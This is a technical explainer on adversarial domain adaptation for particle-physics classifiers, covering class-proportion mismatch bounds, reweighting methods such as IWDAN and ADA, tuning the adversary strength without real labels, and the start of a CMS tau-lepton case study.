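The last difficulty arises when the control sample lies in a different region of the inputs from the data the classifier is applied to. In LHCb's latest search, two muons in every control event have a combined mass within 20 MeV of the φ meson's mass (an MeV is a million electronvolts, used here as a unit of mass). To remove background, the signal selection rejects any event in which a pair of oppositely charged muons has a combined mass within 30 MeV of the φ mass. The two samples therefore do not overlap in this variable, and weighting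 cannot make them overlap. In addition, the third particle is a pion in the control decay but a muon in the signal, so the control decay does not directly test how well the simulation describes a third muon.

If such a gap is unavoidable, a second control sample from another region can help, as long as it is not used in training. If adaptation improves the agreement between real and simulated scores in the first sample but not in the second, the correction probably does not extend to the application data either.

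## When class proportions differ between simulation and reality

Physicists often simulate signal and background in similar numbers so that a classifier has enough examples of each. In the real data, signal may be one event in a hundred or far rarer. Adversarial training then pushes the classifier towards mistakes, because matching the feature distributions across the two domains makes the classifier label the same proportion of events as signal in both.

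### A counting argument

Suppose half of the simulated examples are signal but only 1% of the real ones are. Suppose also that training has worked perfectly, so the features have the same distribution in both domains. The label predictor uses only the features, so it labels the same fraction r of examples as signal in each domain.

If the true fraction of signal is s, a classifier that labels a fraction r as signal must be wrong on at least |r − s| of the examples. Therefore

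ε_sim ≥ |0.5 − r| and ε_real ≥ |r − 0.01|,

and the two error rates add up to at least 0.49, whatever r is. A classifier with no errors on simulation would label half of the real examples as signal, and at least 49 out of every 50 of those would be background.

A stricter threshold does not help much. Suppose signal makes up half of the simulated examples but only 1% of the real ones, and the threshold accepts 20% of the simulated signal and none of the simulated background. Then 10% of all simulated examples pass. If adversarial training has made the classifier's output distribution the same on simulated and real data, 10% of the real examples pass too, and at least nine-tenths of those are background.

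*On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Li, Murias and colleagues, 2019) considers images of the digits 0 and 1, with 10% ones in the source domain and 90% in the target. Knowing the digit is enough to guess the domain with 90% accuracy, so features that identify every digit correctly must allow an adversary to do at least that well. If one domain has 50% signal and the other 1%, knowing the class gives 74.5% accuracy. In both cases, a DANN tries to bring the adversary's accuracy down to 50%, which conflicts with identifying the class correctly.

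Partial matching lowers the minimum error. If the best possible adversary has accuracy a, the fraction labelled signal can differ between the domains by at most 2a − 1, so the error rates must add up to at least 0.49 − (2a − 1). At a = 60%, this minimum is 0.29.

This problem occurs wherever the adversary is attached, as long as the distribution of the classifier's predictions ends up the same on simulated and real data. Zhao and colleagues proved that using separate encoders for the two domains, as ADDA does, does not avoid it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the proof to an adversary attached to any layer, including the output.

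This could matter for the AMS classifier, whose flight sample had a larger share of phosphorus than the 50% in its simulation. If the true share in flight were 80%, perfectly matched features would make the error rates on simulated and flight data add up to at least 0.3. Adversary accuracy close to chance is therefore not an entirely good sign for this classifier.

### The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues

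Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result, which also covers features that match imperfectly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q. With M as their average,

d_JS(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)].

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the class proportions differ by at least as much as the features do, then

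ε_sim + ε_real ≥ ½ · [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]².

The proof for two classes goes as follows:

1. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart. The predictions are computed from the features, so d_JS(predictions) ≤ d_JS(features).
2. The distance obeys the triangle inequality. Going from the true simulated labels to the simulated predictions, then to the real predictions, then to the true real labels is at least as long as going directly from the first to the last.
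3. Within one domain, the squared distance between labels and predictions is at most the difference between the true and predicted fractions of signal. That difference is at most the error rate ε, so the distance is at most √ε.
4. Together, these give √ε_sim + √ε_real ≥ d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features). Since (√a + √b)² is never more than 2(a + b), squaring and halving gives the bound.

For signal fractions of 50% and 1%, d_JS(labels) is about 0.528. With perfectly matched features, the bound is ½ · 0.528² ≈ 0.139. This is correct but much weaker than the 0.49 from counting, mainly because steps 3 and 4 are loose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. The bound is also zero when the class proportions are equal, although matched features can still fail in that case.

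Le, Do and colleagues (2021) proved a version for any number of classes that uses the Wasserstein distance instead, in *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance*. If the loss is the sum of absolute differences between the true and predicted class probabilities, their result gives the same bound as the counting argument. The class proportions differ by 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 and each wrong answer has a loss of 2, so the error rates must add up to at least 0.49.

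### What happens during training

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in four adaptation tasks between MNIST, USPS and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which contain somewhat different proportions of each digit. When they trained a standard DANN, its accuracy on the target domain rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while its accuracy on the source training data kept increasing.

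A decline like this could have other causes, so they also deliberately increased the mismatch by removing 70% of the images of digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapting to the full USPS set. The decline became stronger, as the theory predicts, and was much larger than the variation between five training runs.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause. On digit datasets with similarly unbalanced classes, a DANN also got worse after a few epochs (passes through the training data). The same network kept improving when they corrected the class proportions in the adversary's loss. Without the correction, classes that were more common in the target had collapsed onto classes that were less common there.

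Li and colleagues varied the mismatch more systematically. Their source was MNIST images of the digits 4 and 9, which look similar, with 20% fours. Their target was MNIST-M, a colour version of the same digits, with between 10% and 90% fours. The DANN worked well when the target proportions were close to the source's and got worse as the share of fours rose. This happened even though they had tuned the adversary's strength for the best performance on the target, which requires target labels, and the DANN did much worse with a stronger adversary.

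### Reweighting the simulated examples

The usual repair is to weight the simulated examples by class, as when preparing the adversary's two samples. With w_y = p_real(y) / p_sim(y) as the weight for class y, the adversary's loss becomes

L_domain = −½ · [mean of w_y · ln(1 − q) over simulated examples + mean of ln q over real examples].

With 50% signal in simulation and 1% in reality, the weights are 0.02 for signal and 1.98 for background.

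If the real proportions are unknown, they can be estimated from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose that on simulated test data the classifier labels 90% of signal and 10% of background as signal. If the real data contain a fraction π of signal, the fraction that it labels as signal there should be

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π.

If the classifier labels 10.8% of real examples as signal, then π = 0.008/0.8 = 1%, which gives the weights above. With 10,000 real examples, the statistical uncertainty on π is about 0.4 percentage points.

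For more than two classes, Tachet des Combes and colleagues write the same calculation as w = C⁻¹μ. The matrix C holds the fraction of simulated examples with each combination of predicted and true class, and μ holds the fraction of real examples predicted to be in each class. Here

C = [0.45, 0.05; 0.05, 0.45] and μ = (0.108, 0.892),

and the solution is again (0.02, 1.98). Inverting a matrix estimated from limited data can give unstable or negative weights. They therefore look for the non-negative weights that make Cw as close as possible to μ, with the weighted simulated proportions adding up to 1.

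Their training procedure, called IWDAN, updates the weights as it goes:

1. Set all weights to 1.
2. Train for one epoch with the weighted adversary loss, recording the classifier's predictions on simulated and real examples.
3. Estimate new weights from those predictions and average them equally with the old ones.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The extra computing time is negligible. Li and colleagues estimate the proportions differently, by finding the mixture of simulated classes whose average features best match those of the real data. In the experiment with fours and nines, their estimates were within 0.05 of the true proportions.

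The label predictor needs a separate correction because it was still trained on equal numbers of signal and background examples. Multiplying its odds of signal by 0.02/1.98 accounts for how rare signal is in the real data. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of signal, becomes odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

### How much reweighting helps

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested IWDAN on digit images and on VisDA, where the source is computer renderings of 3D objects and the target is real photographs. They made the skewed versions by keeping only 30% of the source images in half of the classes.

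| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | Estimated weights | True weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, original | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, skewed | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA, original | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, skewed | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |

Skewing the class proportions removed most of the DANN's advantage over no adaptation on VisDA, and reweighting restored most of it. In a separate set of 100 digit-recognition tasks with varying class proportions, IWDAN beat the DANN every time.

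These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to the DANN, whose accuracy later declined. Someone without labels for the real data would not know when to stop training, so the gap could be wider in practice.

IWDAN also reweights the classification loss to give every class equal importance, but this contributes little. On the skewed digits, reweighting only the classification loss raised the DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting only the adversary's loss, with the true weights, raised it to 94.4%.

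Class proportions shift much more in a search for a rare signal than in these tests. Keeping 30% of a class changes its frequency relative to the others by a factor of about three, while going from 50% signal in simulation to 1% in real data changes the odds by a factor of 99.

Small errors in the weights can also matter a lot when the signal is rare. If the weights assume 0.5% signal when the truth is 1%, the counting argument requires an error of only half a percentage point. But a classifier that is perfect on simulation and has perfectly matched features would label only 0.5% of real examples as signal, and so miss at least half of the signal. The matched sample at Carpet-3 contains no simulated gamma rays, which is equivalent to a signal weight of zero. In practice, the adversary puts little pressure on the classifier to hide a rare signal, because the signal makes up so little of the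 adversary's real sample. For the same reason, the adversary can do little to correct errors in how the signal is simulated.

### What the estimate assumes

The calculation of π applied the 90% and 10% rates from simulation to the real data. That is justified under pure label shift, where each class looks the same in both domains, but in that case adversarial training is unnecessary.

Errors in the simulation can make the estimate of π very inaccurate. If the classifier mislabels 12% of real background instead of 10%, it labels 12.8% of real examples as signal, and the estimate rises from 1% to 3.5%. If it mislabels only 8%, the estimate is negative.

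In the constructed example with features A and B, the result is even worse. The classifier that relies on the artefact B labels 95% of simulated class 1 and 5% of simulated class 0 as class 1. It labels no real examples as class 1. The formula therefore gives −6% for the share of class 1 in the real data, when the true share is 50%. Once the encoder has discarded B, the classifier relies on A and the estimate is correct.

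An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same weakness. They gave four digit datasets different class proportions, trained on three and tested on the fourth. One method corrected only for class proportions, using the classifier's predictions. It beat an ordinary network on USPS (92.4% against 89.0%) but did much worse on MNIST-M (42.0% against 57.3%), where the colours make the images look different. Li and colleagues' own method, which combines reweighting with an adversary, reached 94.5% on USPS and 68.2% on MNIST-M. It also gave more weight to the most similar source datasets, so reweighting by class may not account for the whole gain.

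### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace the assumption of pure label shift with a weaker one, generalised label shift. It requires each class to have the same distribution in the two domains after the encoder has processed the inputs:

p_sim(z | y) = p_real(z | y) for every class y,

where z stands for the features. The inputs themselves can look completely different. This makes it far more realistic for simulated data. As Le and colleagues point out, under pure label shift the two domains are just different mixtures of the same classes, so every kind of input found in one also occurs in the other. A computer rendering and a photograph will almost never be the same image.

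Generalised label shift also removes the conflict between matching and accuracy. If it holds, the two error rates add up to at most twice the classifier's error rate on its worst simulated class. The classifier with 90% and 10% rates has an error rate of 10% on its worst class, so the sum is at most 0.2, compared with at least 0.49 under ordinary matching.

Without labels for the real data, nobody can check the assumption directly, and training can only match the real features to the weighted simulated features as a whole. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that this match is enough for the assumption to hold if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and the same region in both domains. But having each class occupy the same region in both domains is close to what adaptation is supposed to achieve.

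The estimated weights can also settle on the wrong values. Suppose the adversary works so well at the start, when all weights are 1, that the features match completely. The classifier then labels half of the real examples as signal, the formula gives π = 50%, and the weights stay at 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the weights are stable in this situation, but note that stable weights are not necessarily correct. In their digit experiments, the estimates moved steadily towards the true weights but did not quite reach them. A sensible precaution is to keep the adversary weak until the weights have had time to move.

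Another approach is to relax the matching instead of reweighting the examples. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) propose a looser condition that treats the source and target domains differently, and report improvements on synthetic and real datasets.

### Adaptive adaptation for a physics measurement

Kharuk extended reweighting to regression by using one weight for each energy bin. In the air-shower benchmark, a mismatch in the energy spectrum alone needed no adaptation. The harder case combines the spectrum mismatch with the physics mismatch, in which the signal falls off differently with distance.

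A standard DANN failed on this combination at every adversary strength. In the first test, the distance between the estimated and true energy spectra was 0.143 without adaptation and 0.14 with the best DANN. The unadapted network's energy estimates covered too narrow a range, while the DANN's covered too wide a range.

Here the adversary's gradient pushes the encoder towards features that are robust to a different fall-off, which helps, and towards removing information about the energy, which hurts. When only the spectrum differs, the loss on labelled simulation limits the harm, because real and simulated showers of the same energy look alike and the encoder cannot distort one without distorting the other. When the physics differs too, the encoder can shift its energy estimates for real showers without worsening those for simulated ones.

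Kharuk's solution is adaptive domain adaptation, or ADA (a different method from ADDA). As at Carpet-3, the adversary has its own set of simulated events, which starts with the experimenter's best guess at the real spectrum. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Train for one epoch, using the current weights in the adversary's loss.
2. Estimate the energy of every real event and every simulated event in the adversary's sample, and sort each sample into ten energy bins.
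3. Divide the fraction of real events in each bin by the fraction of simulated events there, and limit the result to between 0.01 and 30.
4. Set each bin's new weight to 30% of this ratio plus 70% of the old weight, to prevent large swings.

For example, if a bin contains 15% of the real events and 5% of the simulated ones, the ratio is 3. A weight of 1 then becomes 0.3 · 3 + 0.7 · 1 = 1.6.

Kharuk compared ADA with a DANN for three versions of the physics mismatch and a range of starting spectra. The energy scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 0.3 in mean energy is a factor of two. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true spectra.

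| Difference in mean energy between the adversary's samples | DANN | ADA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.008–0.030 | about 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.09–0.29 | 0.03–0.09 |

The DANN did better than ADA when the assumed spectrum was nearly right, because ADA's weights fluctuate during training and add noise to the adversary's loss. Kharuk therefore recommends a standard DANN when the real spectrum is well known.

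ADA would need a change before it could be used on a typical classifier. It uses the ratio of *predicted* fractions as the weight, which works in the benchmark because the network estimates energy very precisely. Classes usually overlap more. In the earlier example, the classifier labels 10.8% of real examples and 50% of simulated ones as signal, a ratio of 0.216 instead of the correct 0.02. The correction with the matrix C removes this error if the classifier's error rates are the same in both domains.

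### When the network's errors affect its own weights

ADA calculates its weights from the predictions of the network it is correcting, so a bias in those predictions also biases the weights. Kharuk found that this could either reduce or increase the error. When the real signal fell off faster than in the simulation, the network underestimated energies. Starting from a spectrum with too many energetic showers raised the estimates, and the error fell from 0.078 to 0.046 as the starting spectrum got worse. When the real signal fell off more slowly, the network overestimated energies. This gave energetic simulated showers more weight, which reinforced the overestimate, and the error grew from 0.05 to 0.09.

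The feedback did not escalate in these tests, but another method Kharuk tried was more vulnerable to it. This method matched the features of real and simulated events separately within each bin of estimated energy. A biased network put real events in the wrong bins, and training then matched them to simulated events of a different energy, which made the bias worse. Adding this method to ADA never improved the results.

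Iterative adaptation tries to correct a bad starting spectrum by repeating the whole training. The spectrum estimated in one round becomes the spectrum of the adversary's simulated sample in the next, until it stops changing. Kharuk tested this with the pulse-shape, physics and spectrum mismatches all present:

| Real signal compared with simulation | Starting spectrum | No adaptation | ADA, first round | ADA, after further rounds |
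| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls off more slowly | Very wrong | 0.07 | 0.113 | 0.045 |
| Falls off faster | Moderately wrong | 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.062 |

In the first case, a single round of ADA was worse than no adaptation, but repeated rounds were better. In the second case, repetition made the result slightly worse, because the network's tendency to underestimate energies carried over from round to round.

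Repetition was most effective when the simulation's only real error was in the pulse shape and the spectra also differed. Kharuk first trained the part of the network that processes individual pulses, using an adversary but no energy labels, and then trained the rest. With the worst starting spectrum, the error after this first round was larger than the unadapted network's 0.057. One or two more rounds reduced it to about 0.01. ADA with an adversary that received one station at a time had an error of about 0.035 regardless of the starting spectrum.

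Kharuk suggests stopping when the estimated spectrum hardly changes between rounds, and treats this as a sign that the result is stable. This is weaker evidence that the result is correct, since a biased network can also keep reproducing its own spectrum. A better test is to start from several very different spectra, or for a classifier several plausible signal fractions, and compare the final results. If they disagree, the result still depends on the starting assumption. Even if they agree, they could share a bias from the simulation, which only an independent measurement of the proportions could reveal.

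## Setting the adversary's strength without real labels

The adversary strength λ largely determines whether training removes an artefact, leaves it in place or ruins the classifier. Researchers without real labels cannot choose λ by comparing accuracy on real examples across several values. Accuracy on simulated examples is no substitute, because an artefact can raise it. In the constructed example with features A and B, tuning λ on simulated examples would lead researchers to choose zero.

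The range of adversary strengths that work can be narrow, and it can change with the mismatch between simulation and data. In Kharuk's air-shower benchmark, when the signal fell off faster with distance than the simulation predicted, values between about 0.04 and 0.09 worked well. A weaker adversary left the energy estimates biased, while a stronger one made the results drift from the true values and vary more between runs. When the simulated pulse shape was also wrong, the range that worked fell to about 0.005 to 0.02.

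### A training recipe

Published trainings suggest the following procedure:

1. Train the encoder and label predictor on simulation alone, and keep the result as a baseline. Tune the learning rate at this stage, since simulated labels are enough for that.
2. Attach the adversary and raise λ gradually from zero to a maximum, λ_max.
3. Repeat for several values of λ_max, about a factor of two apart, with several random seeds for each. (The seed sets the network's starting weights.)

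The usual schedule for λ comes from Ganin and colleagues:

λ(p) = λ_max · (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1),

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 46% of the maximum at p = 0.1, 85% at p = 0.25 and 99% at p = 0.5. An untrained adversary's gradients are mostly noise, so the encoder should not follow them closely at the start. The rise is still fairly quick: in a training of 60 epochs, the length Kharuk used, λ is almost half its maximum after six. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the factor of 10, so there is no reason to think it is the best choice.

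*A deep neural network to search for new long-lived particles* (CMS Collaboration, 2019) used the same curve but replaced 10p with 0.2n, where n is the number of epochs so far, so λ reached 90% of its maximum after 15 epochs. This version doesn't depend on the planned length of training, which is convenient if training might stop early.

Ganin and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during training, using

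μ(p) = 0.01 / (1 + 10p)^0.75,

which falls to about 0.0017 by the end. They chose this formula for stable convergence and a low error on the labelled source domain. The CMS physicists likewise settled how fast the learning rate should fall by training their jet classifier without an adversary first.

Dzhappuev and colleagues stopped the Carpet-3 training when the classification loss on held-out simulation had not improved for three epochs, and found that this made the results stable and reproducible. Early stopping can also prevent the gradual loss of accuracy that over-training causes when class proportions differ. However, the loss on simulation may rise because λ is rising and the encoder is losing an artefact. Stopping then would keep the artefact, so it is safer to start monitoring the loss after λ has levelled off.

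### Choosing an optimiser

Kharuk got the best results with stochastic gradient descent and a momentum of 0.9, the same value that Ganin and colleagues used for images. Momentum adds most of the previous step to each new one, which damps the oscillations between encoder and adversary. Without it, training converged slowly. With the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient, recovery of the target spectrum was three times worse and varied more between runs.

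Kharuk blames Adam's scaling for amplifying the conflict between the two losses. Suppose the class loss contributes 0.40 to a weight's gradient and the reversed domain loss contributes −0.39. The sum is only 0.01, so ordinary gradient descent hardly moves the weight. But if the gradient stays at 0.01, Adam moves the weight as far as it would for a steady gradient of 0.40.

Others have used Adam successfully. CMS physicists trained the tau classifier in *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* with two Adam optimisers, one for the adversary and one for the rest of the network, each with a different learning rate. The 2019 jet classifier also used Adam. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained ten adaptation methods on medical images with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and most of them could produce a better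 model than training without adaptation.

These successes don't show that gradient descent with momentum would have done worse. The CMS physicists also had to judge their results by how well simulation agreed with real data, whereas Kharuk could measure the true error. Starting from a trained tau classifier may have made it easier to keep the losses balanced. If results with Adam vary a lot between seeds, gradient descent with momentum is easy to try.

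### Why published strengths differ so much

The strengths in published work range from 0.005 to 30:

| Study | Task | λ or λ_max | Optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kharuk | Shower energy, wrong pulse shape | 0.005–0.05 | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Kharuk | Shower energy, wrong physics | 0.04–0.09 | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Kharuk | Shower energy, both mismatches | 0.005–0.02 | Gradient descent with momentum |
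| Ganin and colleagues | Product reviews | Usually about 0.31 | Gradient descent |
| Ganin and colleagues | Images | 1 | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Ganin and colleagues | Two interlocking crescents | 6 | Gradient descent |
| Fatkhullin | Higgs bosons at ATLAS | 1.2 | Adadelta |
| CMS tau classifier | Tau leptons | 10 | Adam |
| CMS jet classifier | Jets from long-lived particles | 30 | Adam |

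Much of the variation in λ comes from the size of the task loss. Kharuk's network minimises the squared error of an energy between 0 and 1. When a prediction is off by 0.005, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted energy is only 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. The slope of the domain loss with respect to the adversary's raw score is 0.5 when the adversary gives each domain a probability of 0.5. This is 50 times as large, so a small λ is enough to give the domain loss a comparable effect. A classifier's cross-entropy has slopes closer to those of the domain loss, so it should need a larger λ.

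Classification losses also differ. The tau classifier's loss is the sum of several terms, so it is larger than a single cross-entropy. Carpet-3 uses focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that gives little weight to events the network already classifies well. Dzhappuev and colleagues also multiply the domain loss by 0.2, so the reversed gradient reaching the encoder is 0.2 times what it would be with λ alone.

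The effect of λ also depends on the optimiser. With gradient descent, λ = 30 makes the domain part of each encoder step 30 times larger than at λ = 1. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so λ mostly affects the step's direction, and large values are less likely to make training diverge. The adversary's depth, the schedule and any earlier training of the classifier also change the effect of λ. A published λ can suggest where to start a scan, but the scan is still needed.

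The scan also needs small enough steps. Kharuk's range for the physics mismatch spans little more than a factor of two, so a scan that increases the strength tenfold at each step could miss it. For product reviews, Ganin and colleagues tried nine values between 0.01 and 1, each about 1.8 times the last.

### Signals that do not need real labels

Without real labels, the trained networks have to be judged by a proxy for their accuracy on real data. The adversary's loss is one of the least useful proxies, although it is the most obvious. Kharuk found that it settled at ln 2 whether adaptation succeeded or failed.

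Kharuk then tested four other signals on the benchmark with both a wrong pulse shape and wrong physics. The table shows how closely each signal's ranking of the adapted networks matched their ranking by how well they actually recovered the energy spectrum. A score of +1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means they were exactly reversed.

| Signal | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| How poorly a new classifier tells the domains apart from the frozen features | +0.3 |
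| How similar the domains' features are within each bin of estimated energy | +0.77 |
| How stable one network's estimates are when its inputs change slightly | −0.4 to −0.7 |
| How closely networks trained from different seeds agree | +1.00 |

Training a new classifier on frozen features is a good way to detect a weak adversary, but it can penalise successful adaptation. For example, with the physics mismatch alone, the new classifier's accuracy rose from 83% to 94% even though the adaptation succeeded.

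Comparing features within energy bins is less reliable than its much better results suggest, because a biased network puts real events in the wrong bins. The same problem affected Kharuk's attempt to match features bin by bin. The network trained without an adversary had the worst recovery but the smallest difference between domains by this measure. Kharuk left that network out of the ranking, so the correlation of 0.77 overstates how well the measure works.

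Ranking networks by their stability under small input changes ranked the worse networks higher. A network that has settled on a narrow, wrong spectrum will give the same answers when its inputs change slightly. In the constructed example, the classifier that follows the artefact would be perfectly stable on real data because it assigns every real example to class 0.

Physicists more often rely on agreement between real and simulated scores. The Carpet-3 team used this agreement to judge the effect of adaptation. To choose λ for the tau classifier, CMS physicists compared the *adversary's* outputs on real and simulated events with a χ² test, while monitoring how well the network classified taus. Monitoring classification is essential because a network that gives every event the same score has perfect agreement. If class proportions differ between the samples, good agreement may even be a sign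 of failure.

Agreement also needs to be checked on other data, because training directly encourages it. Physicists trained and tuned the 2019 CMS jet classifier on events with one muon, then confirmed the improvement on a separate sample with two muons.

### Choosing λ by agreement between seeds

Kharuk's rule for choosing λ has three steps:

1. Use the autoencoder test to decide whether adaptation is needed at all.
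2. Train several networks for each λ, changing only the seed. Discard any network whose error on labelled simulation is more than three times the baseline's. If this removes more than 30% of the networks for some λ, drop that λ.
3. For each remaining λ, measure how much the networks' results on real data differ, averaged over all pairs. Choose λ at the *interior* minimum of this disagreement.

The minimum must be interior because networks also agree when λ is close to zero, where they all behave like the unadapted baseline. As λ increases, the adversary changes some networks more than others, and disagreement rises to a peak. It falls when the networks converge on the same solution, then rises again as training becomes unstable. The rule picks the λ with the lowest disagreement beyond the peak.

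These invented numbers show how it works:

| λ | Error on simulation, relative to baseline | Disagreement between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.015 | 1.1 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | **0.009** |
| 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.022 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.001 |

The lowest disagreement is at λ = 0.25, but those networks have collapsed and fail the second step. The next lowest is at λ = 0.001, where the adversary has almost no effect. The rule gives λ = 0.03. With five seeds per value, this small scan takes 30 training runs.

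In every case Kharuk tried, the rule chose a setting whose error on the energy spectrum was within 25% of the best available. But all the cases used one toy benchmark, one small network and a regression task. The rule also only chooses among candidate settings, so it would not have revealed that even the best standard DANN was no better than no adaptation when the physics and the energy spectrum were both wrong.

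The obvious measure of disagreement between two classifiers is the fraction of real examples they put in different classes. This is stricter than comparing their score distributions, which can match even if the classifiers disagree about individual examples.

Kharuk limited simulated error to three times the baseline's only to catch collapsed networks. This limit can be too strict when an artefact makes the baseline's error misleadingly low. In the constructed example, the baseline is wrong on 5% of simulated examples and the properly adapted classifier on 15%, which is exactly at the limit. With a slightly stronger artefact, the rule would reject the correct classifier. Looking for a sudden jump in simulated error as λ increases would be safer than using a fixed ratio.

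### What broader studies found

Computer scientists call a label-free selection signal a validator, and selection with the true target labels an oracle. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation as the validator for their product reviews. They trained a classifier from source to target, labelled the target examples with its predictions, and then trained a second classifier in the opposite direction. The score was the second classifier's accuracy on held-out source examples, whose labels they knew. This doubles the training time, and it can give a bad classifier a high score if the first classifier swaps two classes and the second swaps them back.

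Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested three other validators on 11 image tasks and found that none tracked target accuracy well:

- **Information maximisation** rewards predictions that are confident individually but varied overall. Its score is H(average prediction) − average H(prediction), where H is entropy.
- **Deep embedded validation (DEV)** estimates the target error from labelled source examples, giving more weight to those that look like target examples.
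- **Soft neighbourhood density** rewards features that form dense clusters. It can give a high score to a network that puts everything in one cluster, and on a dataset with 31 classes it selected models with an accuracy of 3.2%, which is chance.

Information maximisation is particularly unsuitable for rare signals. If 1% of real events are signal, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.056, while one that confidently labels half of all events as signal scores 0.693.

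DANNs chosen with DEV were on average 5.5 percentage points less accurate than those chosen by the oracle, and the other two validators led to losses of 9.3 and 11.5 points. On the dataset with 31 classes, a DANN chosen by the oracle was only 5.4 points more accurate than no adaptation, so bad selection can cancel the gain from adaptation.

Musgrave and colleagues got better results by first discarding models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted model's. In the constructed example, that filter would discard the correct classifier, whose simulated accuracy is only 89% of the baseline's. They also examined the code behind 35 conference papers on domain adaptation and found that 30 had used the full set of target labels for selection. Many published accuracies from that period therefore depend on labels that a physicist would not have.

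Adding more validators has not solved the problem. Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 validators on 11 medical imaging tasks, with more than 80,000 saved models. Even the best validator for each task, which they could identify only with target labels, chose models that averaged 6.4 points below the best available. Accuracy on the source domain ranked models fairly well on one task (correlation 0.68) and hardly at all on another (0.07).

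One of their results is more encouraging for DANNs. For a transfer between two collections of brain scans, they report which models eight validators selected. With every validator, the selected DANN was more accurate than the selected unadapted model, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. On that task, imperfect selection reduced the benefit of adaptation but did not eliminate it.

Combining validators helps somewhat. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used each of 13 validators to pick a model from each adaptation method, averaged the selected models' predictions, and chose the single model that agreed best with that average. The gap to the best model was 6.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the best single validator. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows*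 applies a similar consensus test, along with information maximisation, to choose settings for an adversarial method in physics.

The quality of a consensus depends on the models behind it. When Xiong and colleagues used averaged predictions directly as a classifier for chest X-rays, accuracy on one task was 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the model selected using the best validator. Networks trained on the same simulation could also share an artefact, which would then carry over into their consensus.

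A labelled stand-in for the real data removes the need for a validator. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026, first appeared in 2019), which introduced DEV, describes how the organisers of VisDA, a synthetic-to-real image competition, supplied a third dataset, with labels, just for choosing models. Physicists can create something similar by altering their simulation. However, Kharuk's working ranges show that a λ tuned on wrong physics alone would be too strong if the real data also had a different pulse shape. It would be sensible to try several alterations and look for a λ that works for all of them.

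### What a few real labels change

A small labelled sample can do better than a validator. Xiong and colleagues labelled 5 to 25 brain scans, or 1% to 5% of the validation images for other tasks, and chose the model with the highest accuracy on them. Average accuracy was 74.8% with the smallest samples and 79.5% with the largest, compared with 78.2% for the best validator for each task and 84.5% for the best available models.

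Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model is 85% accurate, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points on 25 examples and 1.8 on 400. The uncertainty is worse for rare signals. A random sample of 1,000 events with 1% signal contains only about ten signal events, so a measured signal efficiency of 80% would be uncertain by about 13 points.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) recommends training on target labels instead whenever they exist, because this improves accuracy on the target. But labels used for training can't also provide an independent test. Neither can labels used to choose λ, because the winning model's score on them will be partly luck. If there are only a few dozen labels, it may be best to use them to check whether the adapted classifier beats the unadapted one.

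## Three detector analyses worked through

Physicists have published enough detail about three classifiers at the Large Hadron Collider for readers to follow the whole procedure, from the control sample to the corrections still needed afterwards. One classifier, at CMS, identifies tau leptons. The other two, one at CMS and one at ATLAS, identify jets from hypothetical particles that travel some distance before they decay.

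### How CMS recognises a tau

A tau lepton decays before reaching the innermost layer of the CMS detector, so physicists have to recognise it by its decay products. In about 65% of decays, these include hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. These decays are hard to identify because jets also consist of hadrons, and collisions produce far more jets than taus. Electrons, and occasionally muons, can also look like taus.

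*Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* describes version 2.5 of DeepTau, the network that sorts these candidates. It gives each one four probabilities: genuine tau, jet, electron and muon. Physicists then turn them into a separate score against each kind of background. The score against jets is

D_jet = y_tau / (y_tau + y_jet),

where y_tau and y_jet are the probabilities for a tau and a jet. A candidate with y_tau = 0.90 and y_jet = 0.08 scores 0.92.

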